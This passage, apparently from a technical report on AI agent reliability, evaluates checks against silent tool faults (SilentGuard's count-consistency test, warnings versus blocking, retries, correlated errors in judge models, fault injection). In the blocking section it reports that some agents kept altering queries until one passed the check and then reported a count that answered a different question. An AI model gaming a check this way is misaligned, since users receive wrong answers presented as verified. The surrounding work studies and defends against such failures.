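SilentGuard's main check uses a simple rule about counts. If A and B are conditions and N is the number of matching records, then

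N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 30 did not. A working service returns 90, 30 and 120, and the first two counts add up to the third, as the rule requires. If the service ignores the quality condition, all three queries return 120, and the first two counts add up to 240 instead. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition.

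Two other checks cover mistakes in the request. One changes a filter's value and flags the result if the count stays the same. It caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names on real services. The other rejects any setting in the request that isn't on the service's published list.

In the main experiment, seven open models did the same catalogue-counting task as the GPT-5.6 models. The faults repeated on every call.

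| Measure | Wrong answers with a fault | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| General caution and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Harness accepts only checked counts but leaves the failed one visible | 8.8% | 86.3% |
| Harness removes the failed count and accepts only checked ones | 1.7% | 84.9% |

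The warning had little effect on the models' answers, although their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40 per cent of their wrong answers mentioned it. The task asked for a number, and the faulty count was usually the only one available. Once the prompt allowed the answer that the count could not be determined, many models gave it, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent depending on the model. Allowing that answer without a check made almost no difference.

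After a warning that also named other tools, 37.2 per cent of answers were still wrong, which fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that the list of alternatives matters.

Blocking was the most reliable measure because it took the decision away from the model. The harness removed the failed count, rejected any answer based on an unchecked count, and after two rejections answered that the count could not be determined. With blocking, no model gave more than 3.7 per cent wrong answers. When the harness left the failed count visible, some agents kept changing the query until one passed the check, then reported the count from that query even though the query answered a different question.

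The three versions of GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern. After a warning, Sol gave 11.3 per cent wrong answers, Terra 53.9 per cent and Luna 63.2 per cent. With blocking, the figures were 0.0, 0.2 and 1.4 per cent.

### False alarms and lost answers

A language model given the results of the extra queries wrongly flagged 13.9 per cent of runs without a fault. Rules learned from past results flagged a larger share of runs without a fault (6.2 per cent) than of runs with one (3.5 per cent). Because such false alarms would block valid results, SilentGuard blocks a result only if it fails an exact check, and just warns if it breaks a learned rule.

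The exact count check raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from real services, but it can raise them. If five of the 120 tumour samples have no quality control entry, a working service may return counts of 90 and 25, which add up to only 115. The total can also change between queries in a live database.

Warnings also lowered the GPT-5.6 models' average accuracy when there were no faults, from 92.1 to 71.8 per cent, or to 78.7 per cent when the models were allowed to abstain. The drop is puzzling because correct counts should pass the check and trigger no warning. With blocking, accuracy was 98.1 per cent.

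The main drawback of blocking is that the user often gets no answer. With a fault present, 95.8 per cent of the open models' runs ended with a statement that the count could not be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 per cent. If a quarter of calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67 per cent of questions, and 3.3 per cent of their answers would be wrong. Without it, they would answer 90 per cent, with 24.6 per cent wrong. Blocking is worthwhile if a wrong count does more harm than a missing one.

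SilentGuard also misses faults that keep the counts consistent. On six new kinds of fault, it reduced the rate of wrong results only from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent.

SilentGuard recovered many more answers on nine real services. Dip and colleagues gave the agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, and the agents returned wrong counts in 89.8 per cent of runs. SilentGuard cut that rate to 21.3 per cent and raised correct answers from 3.5 to 69.5 per cent. Its check against published settings did just as well alone, because it rejected the wrong name and listed the valid ones, so the agent could correct its request. The services could get much the same result by rejecting unknown settings themselves.

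### Retries and fallback tools

When a result fails a check, the agent can try again or use another source. Neither works if whatever caused the first failure also affects the second attempt, as happened with the two SRIs.

Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and kept the second response. This raised success on ToolMaze's one-time silent faults from 39.9 to 60.4 per cent, better than SilentGuard's 47.6 per cent. It made almost no difference with lasting faults, and 89.5 per cent of answers on the real services were still wrong.

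Retrying can also do damage. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout after the server has carried out the request. If an agent books a flight and the confirmation gets lost, a second attempt may book another seat. Looking up the booking first is safer, but some systems are slow to show changes, so the agent may find nothing and book again. In the ToolMaze test, the harness that sent everything twice repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend advising a retry only when the call just reads data or the system can safely repeat it.

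Switching to a different tool helps only if that tool uses a different source. Dip and colleagues tried an automatic repair that recalculated a failed count by another route through the same service. On the faults they had designed it for, 57.3 per cent of answers were correct and 3.0 per cent were wrong. On the six new kinds of fault, it returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, 49 of which it had marked as verified.

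One of the new faults imitated a database in which one section did not respond. Of 36 counts, 20 were wrong without any protection and 34 were wrong with the repair. The new route depended on the same incomplete database, so the figures could agree with each other and still be wrong. Two search tools that use one index would have the same problem. ToolMaze's faults, by contrast, affect one tool and leave its substitutes working, so Panthi and Abdelfattah's gains may be larger than an agent would achieve with tools that share a database.

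### Models that make the same mistakes

A second language model can check the first, but the two often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is probably because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. However, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

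Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of such models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another. If k is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, and on two further sets of questions the best single judge beat the majority vote. The correct answers came from a majority of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so part of what Kohli counts as shared error may be reasonable disagreement with the majority.

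Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between these errors, it is

p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

If a model and its checker each accepted 10 per cent of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept 1 per cent. In one of the study's tests, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the correlation between errors averaged 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. With those correlations, both would accept 4.2 per cent of false claims if they were from the same family and 3.3 per cent if they were not. Halving the error rate of the same-family checker would reduce the figure to 2.9 per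 cent, so in this example a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different family. In the study, switching families lowered joint errors slightly with one method of reading the verdicts and raised them slightly with another.

Voting also fails on tasks that every available model gets wrong, as does any other method of choosing among the models' answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended questions, estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models understated the share of such tasks by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

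A checker also needs evidence that the agent didn't have. Dip and colleagues used the same judging model in four ways, which separates the effect of evidence from the effect of blocking.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers when it only advised | Wrong answers when the harness blocked on its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The results of the extra queries as well | 71.2% | 6.1% |

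The extra queries gave the judge evidence that the original response lacked, but this reduced wrong answers only when the harness enforced the verdict.

### Fault injection before release

Developers can run the same kind of fault test on their own agent before users depend on it, but the result depends on which faults they choose. In Ariane 5's system tests, the software that replaced the SRIs could only fail in ways its programmers had thought of. The project reduced this weakness for Flight 502 by adding real SRI electronics to the tests.

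In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their faults on failures that users and developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects and used a language model to classify the failures. Of the failures they used, 71.2 per cent were explicit errors, 19.1 per cent were wrong or malformed content, and 9.7 per cent were delays or missing responses. More than nine in ten were permanent.

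In 450 runs with two open models, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 when a program caused faults. The model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the one with 20 billion.

The proportions are based on reports, so they are a poor guide to how often each type of fault occurs in use. People are more likely to report a fault they can reproduce, which favours permanent faults. They also can't report faults they never notice, so the share of silent faults is probably too low. A release test should include a larger share of silent faults than the reports do.

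A test also has to record whether each fault reached the agent. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault did, in some cases because the agent had answered without calling a tool. Such a run can score well without testing how the agent handles errors. When these runs are left out, the score falls by 67 per cent instead of 60.

*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a program that tests whether a fix to an agent works. The program records a run, then changes one tool response and keeps the others the same, so any difference in behaviour can be traced to that response. After the developer makes the fix, the program repeats the same fault to confirm that the agent now handles it.

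Passing this test shows that the repair works for that fault, but both SilentGuard and the detector by Panthi and Abdelfattah did much worse on faults their designers had not planned for. Developers therefore need a second set of faults, written by someone who hasn't seen the repair, and some runs without faults to count false alarms.
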